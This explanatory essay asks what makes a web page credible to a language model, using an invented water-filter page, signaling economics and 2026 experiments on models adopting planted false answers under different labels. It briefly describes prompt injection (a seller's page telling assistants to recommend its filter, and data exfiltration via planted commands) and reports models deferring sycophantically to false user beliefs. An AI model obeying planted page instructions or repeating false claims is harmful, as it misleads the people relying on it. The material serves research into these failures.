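# What makes a web source credible to a language model: checkable claims, disclosed interests and stated limits

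## What does it mean for a model to treat a web page as evidence?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Because the training text ends at some date and covers many subjects thinly, companies also connect their models to search engines. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude look up web pages while they answer, so a person who asks about a medicine or a kitchen appliance often reads a summary of pages they never open. Readers used to decide for themselves how far to believe those pages, and now the model does much of that work.

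Readers make such decisions with the help of cues. A cue is a feature of a page, or of the label attached to it, that a reader can use to judge how far to believe the page. A company that sells water filters might publish these lines (the company, the laboratory and the filter are invented, and will serve as the standing example):

> Ellery Bridge Laboratory tested our filter and measured 97% lead removal. We make and sell this filter. The test did not cover arsenic.

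The sentence about lead is a **checkable claim**, a statement specific enough that a reader could find it false using the page itself or another source. Anyone can check it by asking the laboratory for the report. A promise of "water you can trust" would be too vague to prove false. "We make and sell this filter" is a **disclosed interest**, a page's own statement of what its author gains if the reader believes it. The remark about arsenic is a **stated limit**, a page's own statement of what it does not show, cover or request. Notices that a page is fiction, a draft or withdrawn are also stated limits.

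### From the web to the answer

Suppose a person with a private well asks an assistant whether a particular filter will make the water safe to drink. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results, usually with a title, an address and a line or two of text for each. The model, or the software around it, picks a few to open. Search rank therefore matters before the model decides what to believe, because a page has to be opened before its contents can affect that decision.

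Pages are often too long to use whole, so many systems split them into passages and score each passage against the question. A common method is to convert both into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. The best-scoring passages go into the context window, which is the text available to the model when it answers. This whole process, from finding pages or passages to putting them in the context window, is called retrieval. The window also holds the person's question, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions. The model generates its answer from all this text and from what it learned in training, one word or piece of a word at a time.

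Passage scoring of this kind rewards relevance to the question, not credibility. A longer version of the filter page might put the lead figure near the top, the remark about arsenic in a section on test conditions, and the sentence about who makes the filter in the footer. A question about lead could then retrieve the first passage without the other two, and the model would answer without the caveats because it never received them. For this reason, many experimenters skip retrieval and put the test passage straight into the context window. This gives them a clean result about how models read, but it doesn't show which sentences retrieval would have selected.

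### One stream of text

A person using a chat assistant sees separate boxes for separate speakers, but the model receives one continuous sequence, with tags marking where each piece came from. The first version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), the public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, described a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The roles were platform, developer, user, assistant and tool. Other developers often use "system" for the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

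A web page the model looks up arrives under the tool tag, as the output of a search or browsing tool. If the person instead copies the filter page into the chat, the same three sentences arrive under the user tag, with or without quotation marks. The role tag therefore indicates how a text reached the model, but not who wrote it or whether the writer can be trusted.

Words under a tool tag pass through the same computation as words under a user tag, so a model treats them differently only if developers train it to. The programmer and security writer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything is eventually joined into one sequence of tokens (the words and word-pieces a model reads), and that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He worries that an attacker could steal a user's private data by planting a command in a web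 page that gets an assistant to fetch the data and send it away.

### Obeying, repeating and weighing

A model can do at least three things with the filter page, and the word "trust" tends to blur them.

A model can obey a web page instead of treating it as evidence. If a seller adds a line to its page telling AI assistants to recommend its filter above all others, and an assistant does so, the model has treated that line as an instruction. Security researchers call planting such a line prompt injection.

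A model can repeat a web page's claim as fact without anyone instructing it to. For example, when a well owner asks about a water filter, the assistant may find a sentence on a page that fits the question and reply that the filter removes 97% of lead.

A model treats a web page as evidence when it takes the text into account in forming an answer but may reject it. Given a manufacturer's page about a water filter, a good assistant might report that the manufacturer cites a laboratory result of 97% lead removal, suggest asking for the test report, and warn that the result doesn't show whether the filter removes arsenic, which can occur in well water.

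Much of the public discussion is about whether models obey commands planted in web pages, and developers have made progress on this. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduced an automated attacker trained to find such weaknesses, reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. These results don't show how models handle planted falsehoods, because a plain false statement contains no command to refuse.

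*Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2026) reports a June 2026 experiment using 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question. With nothing added, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of them correctly. The researchers then put a bare assertion of a wrong option before each question, in the form "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that option. They did not tell the model to use the assertion or agree with it, but GPT-5.5 gave the asserted wrong answer on 72.4% of the questions.

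The figure is probably higher than it would be in web search, because the assertion came in the task input and not from a page the model had looked up. The model may have read it as a hint from the person asking, and deferring to such a hint isn't absurd. The assertion also contained a ready-made answer. When Zhu and colleagues switched to arithmetic word problems that have to be worked out step by step, and supplied a misleading earlier solution, adoption fell almost to zero. They also found that changing a one-word label in front of the assertion had large effects. GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest model; according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in October 2026, though developers can still use it. Even with these caveats, the result is enough to separate the two problems, since it shows that a model can repeat what a text asserts even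 when the text contains no instruction to obey.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about documents

Both companies publish rules on this, and the rules are firmer on obedience than on belief.

OpenAI ranks instructions by a "chain of command". According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each has a level of authority that determines which applies when they conflict. Web pages have no level of their own. The 2024 wording, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, requires the model to assume that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions inside them as information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 kept that default.

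The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said it had reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", but he noticed a change in the list of things that can go wrong. The old list named misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties separately from harmful instructions that come from users or developers. A seller who writes a web page to steer an assistant is one such third party.

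*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, describes a new subsection in the October version of the Model Spec called "Consider context carefully". The subsection covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. OpenAI tells the model not to use such context "merely because it is available", and to weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misread or meant for a different audience. In one example, an agent that pays bills automatically receives an invoice with changed bank details. The agent should neither simply pay the invoice nor discard it, but ask before paying, because the changed details make it suspect.

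Still, the subsection seems to have another main purpose, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as explaining how context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Whether a filter removes 97% of lead, however, is a factual question. An earlier revision, on August 18, 2026, is more relevant to such questions because it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI also concedes, in a line KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so none of this describes what they do.

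Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies less on ranked rules. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says the company wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rules itself. *Claude's new constitution* lists Claude's principals, the parties whose instructions carry weight, as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, so Claude is meant to treat instructions found in them as information, much as OpenAI's models are.

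In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment about how reliable such inputs are. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. These examples are sensible, but they don't explain how Claude should recognize a low-quality website. The filter page is a fair test of that, because it is a sales page, which counts against it, but its author has been more candid than is usual on a sales page.

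### How researchers measure belief

Here, a model "believes" a page if its answers follow the page, which implies nothing about an inner conviction. But a model can give the same answer whether it repeats a claim or weighs it. If the 97% figure is true, a model that copied it and a model that considered it carefully may both write "97%". To tell the two apart, experimenters plant claims that they know to be false, or they change one cue while keeping the claim fixed and see whether the answers change.

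The plainest measure is the **adoption rate**, the share of cases in which a model gives the answer that a supplied text asserts:

adoption rate = (cases in which the model gives the asserted answer) ÷ (all cases)

The number means little without a baseline, because a model might have given that answer anyway. Zhu and colleagues asked the same 500 questions without the assertion, and their results for the bare, unlabelled claim look like this:

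| Model | Correct with no claim added | Adoption rate for the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.4% | 73.4% |

The top and bottom rows have nearly the same adoption rate, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 362 questions, but it had missed only 73 without the claim. Even if all 73 are among the 362, it answered at least 289 questions correctly on its own and incorrectly after someone asserted a falsehood. For Llama-3-8B, a small and much older model, the same subtraction gives a minimum of only 14. It may mostly have used the claim as a hint on questions it could not answer, which is reasonable.

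When a model's inner workings are public, researchers can also compare the probabilities it gives to the planted option and the correct one just before it answers. Zhu and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison detects a shift in preference that is too small to change the final answer.

A **win rate** is how often a model's answer follows one text when another text disagrees with it. Suppose the filter company reports 97% and a consumer group's page reports 60%. This is a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between two retrieved texts or between a text and what the model learned in training. The experimenter puts both pages in the context window and counts how often the answer follows each one. If the pages differ only in one cue, a win rate well above 50% for the page with the cue means the cue helped.

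The order of the pages can distort the win rate. Suppose the company's page wins 90 times out of 100 when it comes first and 50 times out of 100 when it comes second. The fair figure is the average, 70%, but an experimenter who ran only the first arrangement would report 90%. Experimenters also have to decide how to score an answer that reports the disagreement and picks neither side, which may be the best answer available for the well owner. Win rates are also only relative, so the model could prefer a page to a worse one but reject it if it were presented alone.

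The last method is to show the model a page and ask for a **direct rating** of the page's credibility, say from 0 to 10. Ratings are easy to collect, and they work for claims whose truth nobody knows. However, asking for a rating prompts the model to consider credibility, while the well owner's question about drinking water does not. A model might give the filter page 4 out of 10 when asked, then tell the next user as fact that the filter removes 97% of lead.

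## Why should checkable claims, disclosed interests and stated limits raise credibility?

The filter company may have written its three sentences because they are true, or because it noticed that pages with such sentences sell more filters. A reader who sees only the page can't tell which. How much the sentences should raise the page's credibility depends on how often honest and dishonest sellers write them, and on what stops dishonest sellers from copying them.

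### How a cue changes the odds

Call a seller reliable if its factual claims are usually true. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the effect of a cue in one line:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (share of reliable sellers that show it ÷ share of unreliable sellers that show it)

Suppose reliable and unreliable sellers are equally common, so the odds that a seller is reliable start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of reliable sellers name the laboratory that tested their product, but only 20% of unreliable ones do. Dividing 80 by 20 gives 4, so the odds that a seller who names a laboratory is reliable are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If 80% of unreliable sellers start naming a laboratory too, the ratio drops to 1 and the probability falls to 0.5, even though the reliable sellers' pages haven't changed.

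In *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper on how people should respond to new information, favourable or unfavourable, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral when it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so that it changes no beliefs. Milgrom also remarks that, without further assumptions, a signal's form does not affect how much it can convey. A candid tone therefore does not by itself make a page more credible.

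The starting odds matter as much as the cue. In a market where only one seller in five is reliable, the same laboratory's name raises the probability that a seller is reliable from 0.2 to just 0.5. Several cues can raise it further, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Starting from even odds, two independent cues of this strength would give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. If every seller who names a laboratory also copies a line about conflicts of interest from the same template, the second cue adds nothing to the first.

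### An admission that costs sales

Bayes' theorem doesn't explain why unreliable sellers would show a cue less often. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) offers an explanation for the job market, where employers can't observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants can send a signal, which Spence defines as a characteristic they can change, such as education. The signal separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it is harder for the less productive ones to acquire.

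His example has workers worth 1 to an employer and workers worth 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2, counting effort and time as well as money. The employer believes that workers whose education reaches some threshold are the more productive ones, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive worker who studies gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and does better by taking the wage of 1. A more productive worker who studies gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Only the productive workers study, so the employer's belief is correct. The same happens at any threshold between 1 and 2. Below 1 everybody studies and above 2 nobody does, so the employer can't use education to tell the groups apart. Education in the example doesn't make anyone more productive. It works as a signal only because it costs the two groups different amounts.

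The sentence about arsenic can work in the same way. A few well owners with arsenic in their water will read it and buy a different filter. Say each lost sale would have brought $50. An established company might expect to lose $40 of that to refunds and complaints once the customer had the water tested, so the admission costs it $10. A dishonest company that plans to close its website next month would have kept the whole $50, so the admission costs it five times as much.

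This reasoning applies only when a source loses something by admitting a limit. "Results may vary" drives no customer away, so any seller can add it, and it soon stops affecting credibility. A dishonest seller might also deliberately admit the gap on arsenic to make an invented figure on lead more believable. This is profitable whenever the extra credibility brings in more money than the admission loses.

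### Talk that costs nothing

A disclosure such as "We make and sell this filter" takes a few seconds to type. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can verify. In an example from an autumn 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, a firm asks applicants how good they are, and every applicant claims to be good.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information if the sender's and receiver's interests overlap. In the paper's model, the sender knows a number and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in.

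A simple example shows why the seller's message has to be vague. Suppose a filter is equally likely to remove any percentage of lead from 0 to 100, and the seller wants readers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Exact figures are then useless, because a seller whose filter removes 60% would write 70%, readers would learn to subtract 10, and the seller would add more. But readers can still believe two broad labels, "poor" for anything below 30% and "good" for anything above it. Readers who see "poor" will guess 15%, the middle of the lower range, and readers who see "good" will guess 65%. A seller whose filter removes exactly 30% wants readers to guess 40%, which is 25 points from both guesses, and so has no reason to prefer either label. Sellers below 30% prefer "poor" and sellers above it prefer "good", so the labels are honest. If the seller wants to exaggerate by 20 points,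 the dividing line falls to 10%, and at 25 points or more readers can't believe either label.

According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, complete honesty is possible when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, but messages are no better than babbling when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, criticise economists for assuming in some papers that informal talk works well and in others that nobody should ever believe it. The filter seller in the example wanted to exaggerate by a fixed amount, but most companies would like customers to think as highly of their product as possible, however bad it is. Customers learn almost nothing from such a company's praise unless someone can check it.

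The disclosed interest matters because it shows readers how far the company's aims may differ from their own. Someone who had taken the page for an independent review should now give the 97% figure less weight, but should also consider the company more candid, since posing as an independent reviewer would have sold more filters. Formal models of motivated advice are attempts to calculate how much less weight a claim like this should get.

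The company might also benefit from giving up some control. The economist Eric Rasmusen studied a biased party who relies on an intermediary to gather and pass on information, and found that this party does best when others would certainly catch any attempt to impose the bias. The filter company's intermediary is the laboratory. If the company could quietly pressure the laboratory, sensible readers would discount the result even if no pressure was applied, making it less useful to the company. The filter page names the laboratory but not who paid for the test.

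### Silence as bad news

By the argument in Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a reader should assume the worst about that omission. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who can't lie about the number but can be vague. Buyers can infer that a seller who promises at least six apples has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. They can also infer that a seller who gives no number has an empty box. Sellers foresee this, so every seller with apples states the full number, and a seller with none gains nothing by keeping quiet.

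Milgrom reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game, and noted that a buyer who reads that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. A filter company with a result of 97% should therefore publish that figure, since readers would take "over 90%" to mean 90%. Similarly, if a page doesn't mention who paid for the test, readers may guess that the manufacturer did.

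The argument needs no past dealings with the seller, which Grossman stresses because buyers know least about new products. Its other requirements are heavy.

- Sellers can't get away with lying. Grossman assumes that anyone can verify a statement after the sale at no cost. The weight of a diamond qualifies. A doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world does not, because it isn't detailed enough.
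- Buyers know that the seller knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then hide among those with no result, and buyers will think somewhat better of a silent seller than they should.
- Buyers can tell that something is missing. Milgrom says openly that he treats even "I have reported everything I know" as something the buyer can verify.

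Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the available facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that any unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. If a page gives results for lead, chlorine and rust but not arsenic, readers should therefore expect the arsenic result to be no better than the weakest of the three, at least if the results are comparable.

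Admitting that the test did not cover arsenic costs the company sales only because some readers wouldn't have noticed the omission. If every reader already assumed the worst about arsenic, the company would lose no sales by mentioning it. The admission's value as a signal therefore depends on some readers being careless. Careful readers also learn from it that the test left arsenic out, which they couldn't have told apart from a failed arsenic test if the company had said nothing. They should still read the wording closely, because a company that ran a second test and got a bad arsenic result could truthfully write that *the* test did not cover arsenic.

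### When a false claim pays

Sellers on the web can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most real communication between statements that can't be false and statements that cost nothing to fake. One message can also combine free talk with claims that are costly to misreport, as Kartik (2003) assumes in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*. A seller can write "water you can trust" for free, but could be fined for inventing a laboratory result.

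The risk is easy to put into numbers. Let G be what the company gains if readers believe a false figure, L what it loses if someone exposes it, and c the chance of exposure. Lying pays only if

(1 − c) × G > c × L

which is the same as c < G ÷ (G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. At a 10% chance of exposure the company expects to come out 5 ahead (9 − 4), at 20% it breaks even, and at 30% it expects to lose 5 (7 − 12).

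A vague promise has a c of zero, so it is profitable whether or not it is deserved, and readers should ignore it. Naming the laboratory and the percentage raises c by telling people where to look. But c depends on what people actually do with that information. Someone has to contact the laboratory, the contact has to reveal the falsehood, and the news has to reach customers or a regulator. If a check uncovers a false figure four times in five, and half of these discoveries become public, then half of all false figures must be checked for c to reach 0.2.

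The loss L varies a great deal between sellers, and much of it is future business. Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) describes an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect the margin they earn on later sales. A seller with no brand and no plans beyond this month has no such margin to protect. If its loss is 1 instead of 40, lying is profitable until the chance of exposure passes 91%. The same sentence about a laboratory therefore deserves more belief when it comes from a company with more to lose.

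A company can also raise L on purpose by offering a guarantee. Grossman studied guarantees for products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify but whose later failure anyone can observe, such as a car that breaks down. In his model, buyers read anything less than a full guarantee as a sign of poor quality. The filter company could promise a refund to any customer whose own laboratory measures less than 90% lead removal. Grossman has to assume that customers can't cause the failure, which is doubtful for filters because people forget to change the cartridge.

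The 20% rate at which unreliable sellers name a laboratory therefore depends on how many people check. It stays low while enough people do and drifts up towards 80% when they stop. A reader may safely rely on a checkable claim without checking it, provided that plenty of others do check, but if everyone reasons like this, nobody calls the laboratory. Frequent checks make false figures rare, so checking starts to look like a waste of time, and people give it up until lying becomes profitable again.

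### How people judge speakers and websites

Economists can assume a perfectly logical reader, but psychologists have studied how real readers decide what to believe. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms that guard them against misinformation. Vigilance here means adjusting belief in a statement to the speaker's competence and motives. They call it the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can relax because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

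On their account, a good informant must be both competent and benevolent, and may be so on one subject or occasion but not on another. Their example is Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". The filter company is in the same position. It probably knows more about the filter than anyone else does, but by disclosing its interest it warns readers that it also has a reason to mislead them about it.

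People can also be vigilant about a claim itself, whoever makes it. Sperber and colleagues suggest that understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, and that listeners look more closely when the statement conflicts with those beliefs. They then either reject the statement or revise a belief, depending on how firmly they hold the belief and how good the source is. A well owner who has never read about filters knows nothing that could conflict with the 97% figure, but a model trained on thousands of product tests may have learned plenty that could.

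Some psychologists think that people accept a claim first and doubt it later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told people they were learning Hopi words, showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", and then signalled whether each was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care whether these sentences were true. They point to a similar experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which used statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father, and found no automatic acceptance. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often adopted false assertions even when they were about the question it was answering.

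Vigilance works best face to face and weakens as information spreads. When many people repeat a claim they all took from one source, their agreement adds little, and a reputation can grow simply because others have already accepted it. Institutions such as courts, peer review and professional certification make up for some of this, as do search engines. Sperber and colleagues describe Google's ranking as an assessment of pages, based partly on links from other sites.

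Research on websites began with much the same two qualities, under the names expertise and trustworthiness. Fogg and Tseng (1999), in *The Elements of Computer Credibility*, set out definitions for a field that they thought had received too little attention. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, separates four grounds on which people believe a site:

| Type of credibility | What it rests on | Example |
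|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions | An address ending in .org |
| Reputed | Endorsement by a third party | An award from a computer magazine |
| Surface | First impressions | A professional design |
| Earned | Experience over time | A site that a reader has used for years |

Only the last of these requires the reader to have found the site accurate before. Anyone can get the first and third by registering an address or buying a template, so by Bayes' reasoning they should count for little, but people use them anyway. Stanford University's web credibility project studied design choices ranging from visual elements to advertising, and asked whether visitors read a detailed account of a site's fact-checking. One of its studies, from 2003, had over 2,500 participants. *Information Triage*, a paper on how people judge web resources, quotes a prediction by Wathen and Burkell that surface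 features sway casual visitors more than visitors who badly need the information.

In *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, Fogg draws on four years of this research to propose that people first notice an element of a site and then interpret it, so a cue that nobody notices has no effect. If the filter company put its disclosure in pale grey type at the foot of the page, it could claim to have been open about its interest, but few visitors would take that interest into account.

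### When the reader is a model

The core of the argument also applies to models, because Bayes' theorem applies to any reader trying to form accurate beliefs. But the frequencies are harder to get. What a model has learned about which sellers name laboratories comes largely from pages written before its training ended, and sellers can change their pages in an afternoon. Sellers can also question the same assistant their customers use, see which wording gets their filter recommended, and copy it.

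In Spence's model, an employer sees how well new hires work, corrects any outdated beliefs and adjusts the next wage offer. An assistant that recommends a water filter usually doesn't find out whether the water was safe. Its developers could collect these outcomes and train on them, but nothing in an ordinary conversation corrects a mistaken belief about a cue.

Inferring from silence also needs care because a model may have only the passage that retrieval selected, whereas Grossman's buyer sees everything the seller disclosed. If the model assumed the worst about arsenic, it could penalize the company for omitting information that appears elsewhere on the page. The model can treat silence as evidence only if it has the whole page or accounts for having only part of it.

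When a language model reads a page for a buyer, an admission can still lose the seller a sale, but only if the model passes it on. Suppose an assistant gives the filter page extra credit for admitting the gap on arsenic, then tells the well owner about the 97% and leaves out the gap. The company gets the credit and keeps the sale. Dishonest sellers can then make the same admission without risking sales, so it is no longer evidence of honesty.

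The distinction between competence and motive also carries over to models, as does comparing a claim with background knowledge. A model that reads only text misses tone of voice and facial expression, but this matters little, because the research that Sperber and colleagues review found that even trained people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour. The lack of memory of past dealings matters more. A customer who buys a bad filter remembers the brand, warns the neighbours and asks for a refund, whereas a model often doesn't remember the seller from earlier conversations and can't take legal action. L therefore still depends on people, courts and regulators, although a widely used assistant could increase it by no longer recommending a seller that had been caught lying.

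Models could change c far more than L. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. If people stop opening pages because an assistant summarises them, there are fewer such listeners. An assistant that looked for the laboratory report whenever someone asked about a filter could more than replace them, but whether models do this needs to be tested. If their checks exposed a false figure only one time in ten, and nobody else was checking, a company with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40 could still expect to benefit from inventing its 97%.

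## Does labelling a passage as evidence or instruction change what a model does with it?

Software that adds retrieved passages to the context window often labels each one with a word such as "Reference:" or "Evidence:". Developers tend to choose these words for tidiness. One might hope that labelling the filter page "Evidence:" would make the model examine the 97% figure more critically than if it were unlabelled. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of such labels in a June 2026 experiment that planted wrong answers in front of 500 MMLU-Pro questions.

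### One wrong answer under several labels

For each question, the researchers picked one incorrect option at random and varied only the label in front of the sentence asserting it. They counted the claim as adopted only when the model gave that option, which keeps most ordinary mistakes out of the adoption rate.

GPT-5.5 gave the planted wrong answer on 95.6% of questions under "Instruction:" and 80.2% under "Reference:". The rate was 72.4% with no label, 71.6% under "Evidence:" and 11.4% under "Example:". Every question appeared under every label. GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:" on 421 questions, and the reverse never happened.

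The other three models differed widely in how much they adopted, but "Example:" always produced the lowest rate:

| Model | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

The order of the remaining labels varied by model. "Hint:" ranked highest for Qwen2.5-7B, with 89.0% adoption. For Llama-3-8B, the top label was "Zorple:", a nonsense word the researchers included to test the effect of a meaningless label. It raised adoption to 88.4%, 15 points above the rate with no label and slightly above "Instruction:". At least in that small, old model, some of the effect seems to come from having any label at all.

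### More than a reaction to a keyword

A person who reads "Example: The answer is (B)" would probably take it as a sample of how to format a reply and ignore the B. The models may have learned the same convention from their training text, or they may simply react to the word "Example". Zhu and colleagues tested this by putting one label inside another. In this run, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer on 82.6% of questions when the label was "Reference:" alone, but on only 28.2% when that labelled sentence was placed inside an example, as in "Example: [Reference: The answer is (B)]". With "Instruction:" inside the example, the rate was 5.8%. A model reacting to keywords would have responded to "Instruction" wherever it appeared, so the outer label seems to determine how the model interprets everything inside it.

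Still, the "Example:" label didn't completely remove the claim's effect. GPT-5.5 missed 73 questions when it saw no claim, and if those mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine wrong options, about 8 would have matched the planted one. With the claim labelled "Example:", 57 answers matched it.

The researchers also compared the probabilities Qwen2.5-7B gave to the planted wrong option and the correct one just before it answered. They subtracted the log probability of the correct option from that of the wrong one, so a positive result means the wrong option was more probable. The average was +9.2 under "Instruction:", +9.1 under "Reference:" and −5.7 under "Example:". In odds, that is roughly 10,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong option under "Instruction:" and 300 to 1 in favour of the correct one under "Example:". The label therefore changed which option the model gave the higher probability,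 not just how it worded its reply.

### Where the effect fades

On the arithmetic word problems, where the planted text was a misleading earlier solution, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 0% of the time. A different model, DeepSeek Chat, was given a blunter hint and adopted the wrong answer 7.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that models adopt a claim most readily when they can reuse it directly as the answer. Working through a sum step by step produces a separate number, which then competes with the planted one. The problems were also at school level, so GPT-5.5 may have been more confident in its answers. Neither explanation offers the well owner much reassurance, because a model can't work out how much lead a particular filter removes by reasoning alone.

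Two other variations were closer to ordinary web use. In one, the researchers embedded the wrong answer in a short passage. GPT-5.5's adoption rate fell to 29.8% with no label, 39.4% under "Reference:" and 23.2% under "Example:", so the label changed the rate by 16 points instead of 84. In the other, they removed the option letters and asked for a short phrase. Adoption with no label dropped from 72.4% to 15.2%, but under "Reference:" it stayed at 76.0%, compared with 52.6% under "Instruction:". The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how any deployed assistant would behave, and only the low rate under "Example:" held in every variation.

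### Weighing a claim or giving the expected answer

The most puzzling of these results is that the "Evidence:" label lowered adoption by only four questions out of 500. The planted sentence contained only an assertion, with no evidence, and GPT-5.5 could answer most of the questions correctly unaided, so a label that prompted scrutiny should have lowered adoption much more.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 did weigh the claim and thought the source was good. Suppose a reader who is right 85% of the time disagrees with a source that is right a share *s* of the time. If their mistakes are independent and fall evenly over the wrong options, the source is the likelier of the two to be right when

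0.15 × *s* > 0.85 × (1 − *s*)

which means when *s* is above 0.85. So a model as accurate as GPT-5.5 should generally follow an anonymous sentence only if it expects such sentences to be right more than 85% of the time. That isn't an absurd expectation in an exam-style prompt, where a line saying "The answer is (B)" often comes from an answer key.

The other explanation is that GPT-5.5 took the sentence to be the expected answer and gave it, whatever it would have said otherwise. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) shows how large this kind of effect can be. The experiment put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 100 factual questions and changed only the instructions. When the prompt said to use only the document, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer every time. When the prompt said to use its own knowledge and warned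 that the document might contain errors, it gave the false answer 6.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 100% to 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 fell only to 70.8%. A model that follows the document in the first condition is just doing the task, so its answer doesn't show what it would assert on its own account. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that a conflicting passage can help or harm performance, depending on whether the task calls for the passage or the model's own knowledge.

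Most people who consult an assistant don't label a passage as evidence or instruction. In a larger run of 450 questions, Jeripity Venkata put the false sentence before the question without labelling it, and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time, almost as if it had been instructed to. Some of this reliance was sensible, since the model answered only 62% of the questions correctly unaided.

Approval-seeking is unlikely to explain why a model adopts a user's false belief. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They told every model that only factual correctness counted, and also told it either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases.

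The same researchers attributed wrong answers to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. This is the best evidence here that models give some weight to a source's stated accuracy, but it doesn't show that they weigh it well. Shapira and colleagues don't suggest that models update by Bayes' rule.

### A test that would tell them apart

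Zhu and colleagues planted only false claims, so their results cannot distinguish a label that makes a model careful from one that makes it ignore everything. Another of Shapira and colleagues' comparisons, in which half the suggested answers were correct, shows why this matters. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was less likely to adopt suggestions from either source, but not obviously better at judging which ones to adopt.

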